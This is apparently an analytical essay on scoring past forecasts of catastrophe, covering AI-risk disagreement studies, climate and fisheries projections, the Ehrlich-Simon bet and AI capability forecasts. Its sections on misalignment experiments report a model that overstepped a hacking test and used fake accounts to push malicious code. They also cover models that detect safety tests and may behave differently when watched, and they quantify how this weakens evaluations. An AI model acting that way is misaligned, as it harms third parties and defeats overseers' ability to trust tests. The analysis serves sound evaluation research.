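After running the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute searched for such questions more systematically. Few people had changed their minds during the tournament, and the institute wanted to know why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in spring 2023 that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on other questions, and all the worried participants were experts in the field. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their estimates for 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

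| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

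The small shift in the worried group's estimates doesn't show that the sceptics persuaded them. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between their estimates.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if it did, and the worried group would be reassured if it didn't. Yet on average the answer should narrow the gap between the median pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

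Part of the reason is that people with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction on average, because they would have moved already. A question therefore narrows the gap on average only if the two sides disagree about how likely each answer is. Individual answers can still have large effects. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a one-in-five chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to about 6%, while the other would raise it to about 30%.

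The worried participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were not strong cruxes. For a sceptic to move from 0.12% to 20%, their odds would have to grow about 200-fold. That would take eight independent results, each as strong as the Olympiad medal at its full value of two to one. Since a medal is only weakly relevant to extinction, the true number would be far larger.

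Much of the disagreement was about timing. Over 1,000 years the groups' estimates of severe harm were close, though that category is much wider than extinction and includes large falls in well-being. The groups also started from different worldviews, with the sceptics assuming that the world usually changes slowly and the worried participants noting that the arrival of more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

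Twenty-two people can't represent everyone who holds these views, and the worried participants were recruited through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Other researchers might find better questions. But the result fits the Olympiad bet, because in both cases the questions people could settle soon had little bearing on the one they disagreed about.

### What misalignment experiments can test

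Experiments on today's models can test parts of the theory of AI catastrophe. Researchers can find out whether ordinary training sometimes produces a model that acts against its developers' wishes, whether their methods detect it, and whether a remedy that works on one model also works on a stronger one. They can't observe what a model would do if it had a real chance of defeating everyone, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares think the first critical try is so dangerous.

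In August 2026 AISI reported an unplanned result of this kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the company's Claude Mythos 5 model went beyond the scope of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. In one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

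This is strong evidence against the view that present training reliably keeps a model within its task, although the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its public models were off. It is much weaker evidence on whether a model's drives are alien or human, because a model that goes too far in pursuing its assigned goal fits either theory, and neither side had published a probability for such behaviour.

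Newer models behaved better, and Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Either training had improved, or the models were more aware that someone was evaluating them. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, so observing it doesn't show which is right.

### When models suspect a test

AI models now commonly detect when they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees this in its newer models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

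How much this weakens a test depends on how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time. A dangerous model passes 30% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, but if it does, it behaves like a safe model and passes 95% of the time.

| Share of tests a dangerous model recognises | Chance that it passes | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a failure |
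|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 3% | 61% |
| 50% | 63% | 7% | 45% |
| 90% | 89% | 9% | 20% |
| 100% | 95% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the test provides no evidence either way. In the third row, a pass provides almost no evidence of safety, but a failure still doubles the probability of danger. Repeating the same kind of test many times doesn't solve the problem if the model recognises all of the tests for the same reason.

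A model may also notice a test and behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved well only because it noticed the test. Suspicion can make evidence of danger less reliable too, because a model that takes a contrived scenario for fiction might misbehave in it and behave well in real use. Both reassuring and alarming results are hard to interpret unless researchers know how much a model's behaviour changes when it believes the situation is real.

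### Holding claims of safety to the same standard

The companies also make forecasts, in their case that catastrophe won't happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. One of its claims was that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, its knowledge of how it had trained the current models, and tests of the models themselves. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise evaluations more often than it believed.

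Like the case for doom, this argument reasons from what people have observed to something they haven't. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined it for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of their alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

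That last doubt is the most serious. If the methods would probably have given a reassuring result even for a dangerous model, the claim of low risk has not passed what Mayo calls a severe test. (The review was a fairly light one. Its authors worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.)

METR has raised similar doubts about automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from such research was "very low". In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the company's models as of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Neither a weak argument for safety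 nor an untestable argument for doom shows whether a model is dangerous.

If a model is safe mainly because it can't yet do enough harm, the claim that it is safe also needs an expiry date. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow by a factor of about two and a half between mid-July and early December, so a judgement about the July models is weak evidence about those that followed. A company that calls the risk low could state in advance the level of ability at which this reason stops applying, and how often its tests would catch a model that had been deliberately made unsafe. Yudkowsky and Soares, and Barnett and colleagues, could each name a result in present models that would lower their confidence.

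## Scoring environmental forecasts whose date has passed

Environmental scientists and campaigners have predicted disasters by specific dates since about 1970, and many of those dates have passed. Critics usually score such a forecast by checking whether the disaster happened, while defenders look for a reason why the failure shouldn't count. Some of those reasons are good and others are excuses, and the outcome alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

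### Catastrophes that nobody sees come true

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 had expired, and all 48 had failed. This failure rate can't show whether the forecasters were careful or reckless, because apocalyptic forecasts, as Rode and Fischbeck point out, "are observed only in their failure". Anyone who counts them lives in a world where the apocalypse hasn't happened. If 48 forecasters had each correctly warned of a 2% chance that civilisation would end by a certain year, survivors would still find 48 failures.

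This survivorship effect applies only to forecasts that nearly everyone will die. People would still be around to notice if hundreds of millions starved or the sea covered a dozen cities. If forecasts of such disasters came true 10% of the time, independently of each other, the chance of 48 failures in a row would be about 0.6%. The forecasts aren't independent, because a single catastrophe could fulfil many of them at once, so the 48 failures amount to far fewer than 48 tests. The failures are still evidence of overconfidence, since about 43% of the 79 predictions were made without mentioning uncertainty.

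The sample also favours bad forecasts. Rode and Fischbeck included only predictions of a climate catastrophe, which excludes a scientist's projection of half a degree of warming. They found that forecasts that mention uncertainty have a smaller online presence, and that scientists mention it far more often than other people do. Anyone who collects memorable predictions will therefore tend to find confident ones by non-scientists. Short horizons are overrepresented too, because many forecasts with longer horizons have not yet expired. Only 11 of the predictions date from 1970 to 2000, so at least 37 of the 48 expired ones were made later and set a date less than 20 years ahead.

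Some of the dates were deadlines for action. In March 2009 the then Prince Charles, one of the forecasters Rode and Fischbeck have criticised, said that the world had less than 100 months to change its behaviour before it risked catastrophic climate change. The 100 months ended in July 2017. He hadn't predicted a catastrophe for that month, so its absence doesn't refute him. But he claimed to know a point of no return and gave no calculation that anyone could check, so his claim should be scored as unsupported rather than false.

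### Separating physics from emissions

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, chose their sample by a rule that ignored the forecasts' accuracy. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both global temperature and the pressures driving it, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. They followed the resulting 17 projections from publication to 2017 or to the end of the projection. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

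A climate model can get the temperature wrong because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, mentions old models that assumed 450 ppm of carbon dioxide by 2020, when the true figure was about 414. No amount of physics could have told the modellers how much coal people would burn. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also calculated how strongly each model responded to the pressure it assumed:

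implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

Forcing is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human influences such as greenhouse gases add to the climate system. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds 3.7. Suppose a model assumed that forcing would grow by 0.5 a decade and projected 0.25 °C of warming a decade. Its implied response to a doubling is 3.7 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 1.85 °C. If forcing really grew by 0.4 a decade and the planet warmed by 0.20 °C a decade, the real response is also 1.85 °C. The temperature projection was 25% too high because the model overestimated the growth in forcing, but it got the response to forcing right.

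On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, including five that had failed on temperature. One projection that had passed on temperature failed on this measure. The table shows some of the changes. A skill score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the projection did no better than predicting no change.

| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on implied response | What happened |
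|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 (inconsistent) | 0.79 (consistent) | Assumed too much forcing |
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 (consistent) | 0.41 (inconsistent) | Responded too strongly, but assumed too little forcing |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 0.19 (inconsistent) | 0.42 (inconsistent) | Responded too weakly |

James Hansen presented his projections to the US Congress in 1988. The middle one, Scenario B, overestimated warming by about 54%, and critics have often cited it as a failure. But it assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to correct for this leaves an error of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

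The Mitchell projection is the reason to trust the method. A correction that only ever rescued failures would be an excuse, whereas this one also exposed a success that came from two errors cancelling out. It did not raise the average skill score, which was 0.69 on both measures. Passing the test is not always impressive, though. For the IPCC's 2001 report, the skill on implied response could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98, and a test that loose would let many wrong models through. (Gavin Schmidt, one of the four authors, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's model, but the team published its data and code.)

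The correction was possible only because the modellers had published the forcing or the concentrations they assumed. It helps assess a model's physics, but some people need the forecast itself to be right. A city that built sea walls in 1988 based on Scenario B would have needed the right temperature, whether an error came from the assumed forcing or from the physics.

### A bet on metal prices

The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to make resources scarce. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged him to name raw materials that would become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bet that $1,000 worth of them would rise in price over ten years. By 1990 the basket's price had fallen by 36% after inflation, according to HumanProgress' *Luck or insight*, and Simon received a cheque for $576.07, the difference in 1990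 dollars. People have cited the result ever since as proof that environmentalists make false predictions.

Ehrlich and Simon had close to even chances of winning a ten-year bet. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, and Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods. The actual bet, from 1980 to 1990, fell in one of the 15 worst periods for Ehrlich, and the period ending in 2008 was his best. But the periods overlap, so they are not 99 separate tests. For example, 1980–1990 and 1981–1991 share nine years. Kiel and colleagues also cite an earlier count that used the ten separate decades of the 20th century, in which Simon would have won five by large margins.

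HumanProgress, which takes Simon's side, reran the bet by dividing the price of the metals by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers instead of adjusting for inflation. By this measure, Simon wins 54.2% of 110 periods, and 69.9% of the 73 that remain when years in which the United States was at war are excluded. (The original contract had a war clause.) The working time needed to buy the basket of metals fell by 87% between 1900 and 2019. The usual winner therefore depends on whether the price of the metals is measured against other goods or in hours of work.

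Neither measure captures what the two men disagreed about. Recessions, cartels and speculation all move metal prices. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, adds that prices reflect how scarce one resource is relative to others, not how scarce resources are overall. Suppose prices fall in 60% of decades if Simon's theory is right and in 40% if Ehrlich's is. Simon's win then favours his theory by a factor of 1.5, which should barely change anyone's view of who was right.

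Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered to bet that 15 trends, including carbon dioxide, temperature and species loss, would get worse between 1994 and 2004. Simon refused because he thought the trends were too remote from human welfare. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), by a friend of Ehrlich's, replies that clean air and a stable climate matter greatly to welfare but have no market price, so a bet on metal prices could never detect their loss. That is a good criticism of the first bet, but some of the new trends would also have been poor tests, because an optimist could also expect carbon dioxide to keep rising.

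Losers on both sides have easily dismissed such results. Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, described a $100 bet that Hansen won against the climate sceptic Hugh Ellsaesser when 1990 set temperature records. Ellsaesser thought Hansen had been lucky and said, "It doesn't change my opinion of what's going on."

### All the fish by 2048

*Impacts of Biodiversity Loss on Ocean Ecosystem Services* (Worm, Barbier and colleagues, 2006) projected that all the species people fish would collapse by the middle of the century. The year 2048 appears only once in the paper, in brackets near the end. The press release put much more emphasis on it, according to *Fisheries in 2048*, a page by Sustainable Fisheries UW, which is based at the university of one of the main critics. Mongabay's *All stocks of wild seafood species to collapse by 2048* (2006) quotes the lead author, Boris Worm,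 as saying that the collapse would happen "if the long-term trend continues".

The date came from a curve fitted to catches from 1950 to 2003:

share collapsed (%) = 0.0168 × (years since 1950)^1.8992

The curve passes 100% in about 2048 and reaches an impossible 127% in 2060. The formula describes past data and includes nothing about fish, boats or laws that would make the trend continue or stop.

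The paper's measure of collapse was also a problem. It counted a species as collapsed when the catch fell below 10% of its recorded maximum, but catches also fall when governments restrict fishing. A 2007 comment in the journal *Science*, reprinted in California Wetfish's *Biodiversity Loss in the Ocean*, gave the example of haddock on Georges Bank, off New England. The 2003 catch was 8% of the 1965 peak, so the stock counted as collapsed, even though the mass of breeding fish was 91% of its 1965 level.

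Worm and one of his critics, Ray Hilborn, met in a live broadcast debate and, as Worm told The Coast, realised that they agreed on more than it first appeared. With 19 other researchers, they pooled catch records, scientific surveys and estimates of how many fish were in the water. In *Rebuilding Global Fisheries* (2009), they found that 14% of the assessed stocks had collapsed by 2007, meaning that less than 10% of the unfished biomass remained. The 2006 curve gives 36% for that year. Fishing pressure had recently fallen in five of the ten ecosystems they studied closely.

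But they also found that 63% of assessed stocks were below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch and needed rebuilding, and that the number of collapsed stocks was still rising. Most of the assessed stocks were in well-managed fisheries in rich countries, so stocks worldwide may have been in worse condition. The critics were right about the date, but overfishing was widespread, as Worm had said.

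The year 2048 is still ahead, but nobody has to wait for it, because the curve implies a value for every year on the way. For 2026 it gives 63% collapsed. In June 2026 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization classed 62.4% of fish stocks as sustainable, as MSC (2026), a body that certifies fisheries, reports. That leaves 37.6% overfished, and a stock can be overfished without being anywhere near collapse. The two figures count different things, but the gap is too wide for that to save the projection. (The sustainable share was 64.5% two years earlier. Because the method changed, the decline may not be entirely real.)

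### Dates for an ice-free Arctic

Scientists usually call the Arctic Ocean ice-free when less than 1 million km² of sea ice remains. In 2012 the Cambridge physicist Peter Wadhams told the *Guardian* that this would happen in the summers of 2015–16. Carbon Brief's *Arguing over when the Arctic Ocean will be ice free* suggests that he had extended a curve fitted to estimates of ice volume. In June 2015 Wadhams forecast 0.98 million km² for that September, but the outcome was 4.6 million, according to the climate science blog Climate Lab Book. A forecast that repeated the previous September's figure, about 5.2 million, would have been off by 0.6 million instead of 3.6 million.

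Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, dismisses this and a similar prediction as "nothing more than exponential extrapolation of a curve". Even a straight line is unreliable here. The yearly minimum averaged about 7.0 million km² in the early 1980s and fell to a record low of about 3.4 million in 2012. A line drawn from 1982 to 2012 reaches 1 million in 2032. The minimum in 2026 was 4.6 million, and a line drawn from 1982 to 2026 reaches 1 million only around 2092. The dates differ by 60 years because the first line ends in a year when the minimum was unusually low.

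*When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?* (Overland and Wang, 2013) compared three ways of forecasting the date. Extrapolating ice volume gave 2020 or earlier, assuming further sudden losses like those of 2007 and 2012 gave 2030, plus or minus ten years, and climate models gave 2040 or later. Only the first date has passed. An earlier paper, *A sea ice free summer Arctic* (Wang and Overland, 2009), used selected climate models to estimate a central date of 2037 and a one-in-four chance of an ice-free September by 2028, so plenty of ice remaining in 2028 would count only slightly against its forecast.

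Wadhams's failed forecast should therefore count against his method, not against everyone who expects the ice to disappear. The climate scientist Ed Hawkins told Science Feedback that the vast majority of experts had disagreed with such early dates when Wadhams and others announced them.

The failed dates don't show that the ice is safe. The 20 lowest minimums on record all occurred in the last 20 years, according to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, puts the typical minimum 34% below that of the early 1980s but finds no significant trend since 2007. A critic who extrapolates from that flat stretch repeats Wadhams's mistake in the other direction. Natural variability can speed up or hide a decline for years, whether or not summer sea ice has a critical point.

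### Disasters that people averted

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Countries agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Today the ozone layer outside the polar regions is only about 2% thinner than it was before 1980. Someone who looked only at this outcome could list the warning as another false alarm.

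To score the warning about CFCs, people need to know what would have happened if countries had kept making them. Nobody can observe that, so researchers simulate it and call the result the "world avoided".

1. They run a model of the atmosphere's chemistry and winds with the CFCs that people really emitted, and check that it reproduces the measured ozone.
2. They run the same model again with emissions that keep growing.
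3. They take the difference between the two runs as the effect of the cuts.

In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA published a simulation of a world without the treaty, in which CFC production grew by 3% a year. Compared with 1980, the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stayed constant until about 2053 and then almost vanished within five years. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues published a simulation that used the weather of actual years instead. They found that without the treaty, the unusually cold Arctic winter of 2011 would have produced a deep ozone hole, and the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013.

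The most doubtful assumption in the simulations is that emissions would have kept growing. The United States and a few other countries had already restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, and others would presumably have acted once the damage became obvious. The treaty may therefore have achieved less than the simulations suggest. But the original warning was about what would happen if emissions continued, so a simulation with continued emissions is the right comparison for it.

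The main warning succeeded, but ozone science also had failures. Schmidt notes that nobody predicted the Antarctic ozone hole, although chemists knew the reactions behind it in theory, and that a 1992 prediction of ozone loss over the Arctic failed.

Any forecaster can say that a disaster didn't happen because people listened. The claim deserves belief if it meets four conditions:

- The forecaster said in advance that the disaster depended on people failing to act.
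- People acted after the warning, and on a large enough scale to matter.
- The control variable responded. Chlorine from CFCs and similar chemicals peaked in the atmosphere in the 1990s and has declined since.
- A comparison shows the disaster, or its beginnings, where the action is missing. This can be a model that someone has checked against real data, or a place where people did not act.

Ehrlich's most famous forecast fails the first condition. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines killed millions in that decade, far fewer than he forecast. More productive varieties of wheat and rice are one explanation, but Ehrlich had said that no such effort would prevent the deaths.

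Defenders of the 2048 projection could say that its warning led governments to restrict fishing. However, the 2009 study found that fishing pressure in the improving ecosystems had been falling since the 1990s, so the improvement began long before the warning.

The fourth condition is hard to apply to the millennium bug, a fault that made some computers misread the year 2000. The United States spent roughly $100 billion on repairs. Little went wrong there, or in Italy and Russia, which had prepared much less. This suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary, but does not prove it, because Italy and Russia depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had repaired.

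### Scoring an expired claim

In 1989, Noel Brown of the United Nations Environment Programme warned that rising seas could wipe entire nations off the face of the Earth if people did not reverse global warming by 2000. Critics often call this a failed prediction because the Maldives still exist.

1. Find the original words. The warning comes from an Associated Press report of June 1989, which mostly paraphrases Brown. It also has him saying that temperatures would rise by 1 to 7 degrees, presumably Fahrenheit, over the next 30 years.
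2. Work out what the date refers to. The year 2000 was a deadline for action, and Brown gave no year for the flooding. Dry land in the Maldives therefore doesn't refute him. The temperature range does have a date, 2019, so that is the part to score.
3. Check whether the conditions held. People did not reverse the warming by 2000, so the warning about the sea still stands, and Brown could not say that they had averted the danger. If they had acted, his claim would have had to meet the four conditions above.
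4. Correct for wrong assumptions only if the forecaster published them, and correct successes in the same way as failures. The report gives no figures for emissions, so Brown gets no correction.
5. Compare the forecast with what happened, using the quantity it was about. The Earth warmed by about 1.1 °F between 1989 and 2019, just inside the bottom of Brown's range. If only a proxy is available, estimate the likelihood ratio. If the forecaster gave a probability, use the Brier score.
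6. Compare it with a simple rival. Someone who had extended the warming of the previous 20 years would have said a little under 1 °F, much closer than the middle of Brown's range, 4 °F.
7. Decide what the result says about the larger claim. Brown also said that governments had ten years before the greenhouse effect went beyond human control. He named no measurement that would show this, so his temperature range can't confirm or refute it.
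8. Score other forecasts chosen by a rule that ignores how they turned out. Critics remember Brown's warning because it sounds absurd today. A fair sample of climate forecasts from the late 1980s would also include Hansen's.

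## Scoring AI forecasts whose date has passed

The dates of many forecasts of AI capabilities have now passed, and on the whole the forecasters underestimated progress. Hardly any dated forecasts of an AI catastrophe have reached their deadline, so people deciding whether to trust such a warning look at how well the forecaster predicted other things, or at older warnings that never had a date.

### The 2022 tournament, three years on

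Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

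| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvement in language models produced all four of these results, so together they count for little more than one. A single result favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of between two and four. If the four were independent, they would favour it by about 65 to one.

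*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

Expecting slow change served the superforecasters better on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". One reason is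 that many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen.

The institute had hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried about catastrophe, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The test could have missed a real link, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly, and someone's score on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons is a poor guide to how well they understand AI. Still, neither the worried nor the unworried can claim that the record so far favours them.

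More forecasts can be scored in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed dated forecast about AI, is a story that describes the coming years step by step. In the story, AI learns to do all the programming at a leading company in early 2027, takes over AI research, and soon far surpasses people. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

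A story with this much detail is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it made 30 independent predictions, each 90% likely to come true, there would be about a 4% chance that all of them did. Kokotajlo and colleagues also said that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. It is fairer to ask how fast events are moving compared with the story and which kinds of prediction failed.

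| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a standard test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| It earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| It is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0–2 months |
| Its model could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons | OpenAI and Anthropic both moved to a higher risk level for such weapons |
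| Chatbots cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24 | Grok called itself "MechaHitler" |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | Its main developers still compete |

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo's team put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the story's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and the pace of METR's time horizons was either 66% or 104%, because the team had originally published a graph with an error. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the overall figure to 70–90%. It named public attention to AI as its biggest error, since the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. It also doubted that the leading companies had reached the level of security in the story. The forecasters graded themselves, but they published their misses.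 An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favorable, finding the mid-2025 predictions only about a month late.

Their own expected dates first moved later and then earlier. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s. By April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The dates moved earlier partly because they now thought time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months. The latest estimate from Kinniment and colleagues is shorter, at 3.6 months.

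The biggest revision came in November, after METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). By that measure, events are five months ahead of the story. They all now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

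This is a large change to base mainly on one heavily redacted report. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up, the same calculation puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4, so the five-month lead depends on the central estimate. The team's own model also failed to predict the figure of 1.7. Three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions, it gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

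AI 2027's predictions of capability up to December 2026 have therefore held up well. Progress was at first somewhat behind its schedule and is now ahead of it on one important measure. The dates for the story's central event, a superhuman programmer in March 2027, and for its predictions of disaster have not yet passed. Its closest thing to an expired prediction of harm is about bioweapons, but that prediction concerned what a model could help people do. AI 2027 is therefore not yet evidence for or against the reliability of forecasts of AI catastrophe.

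An older forecast by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), did include harm. He correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while they reason, and the rough size of the largest training run in 2024. But *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) notes that most of his political and cultural predictions in it failed. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split along ideological lines, and AI that shifts people's political views. He now says he was "probably just wrong" about the last of these. This matters for his point-of-no-return forecast because persuasion was one of his routes to that point, and the one Karnofsky doubted most.

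In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. The one clear miss was the prediction that openly available models would fade, which supported much of the essay's argument about geopolitics.

### Forecasts that AI was far off

Forecasts that a capability was decades away can be scored too, and some have failed badly. In December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium problem, though mathematicians may take several years to validate it. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

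A researcher who gave 2054 as a median date may have allowed some chance of a much earlier one, but almost nobody allowed much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits he gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, although he had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. He also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Most others on the same forecasting panel had expected less than he did.

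The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, dismissed a July 2025 forecast of such progress by Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, as "pure fantasy". Marcus gave no probability, so we can't calculate a Brier score, but the phrase suggests he thought the forecast was very unlikely to come true. Other sceptical claims of his have done better. He correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025. At the end of 2024 he also offered a clearer test of his views than sceptics usually do, by making a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from understanding a new film to writing a prize-worthy book.

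More cautious believers in rapid progress have also revised their views. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough. That claim is still open. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* concedes an error about software tasks that a computer can easily check. Time horizons on those tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while the author had expected them to be four times as long.

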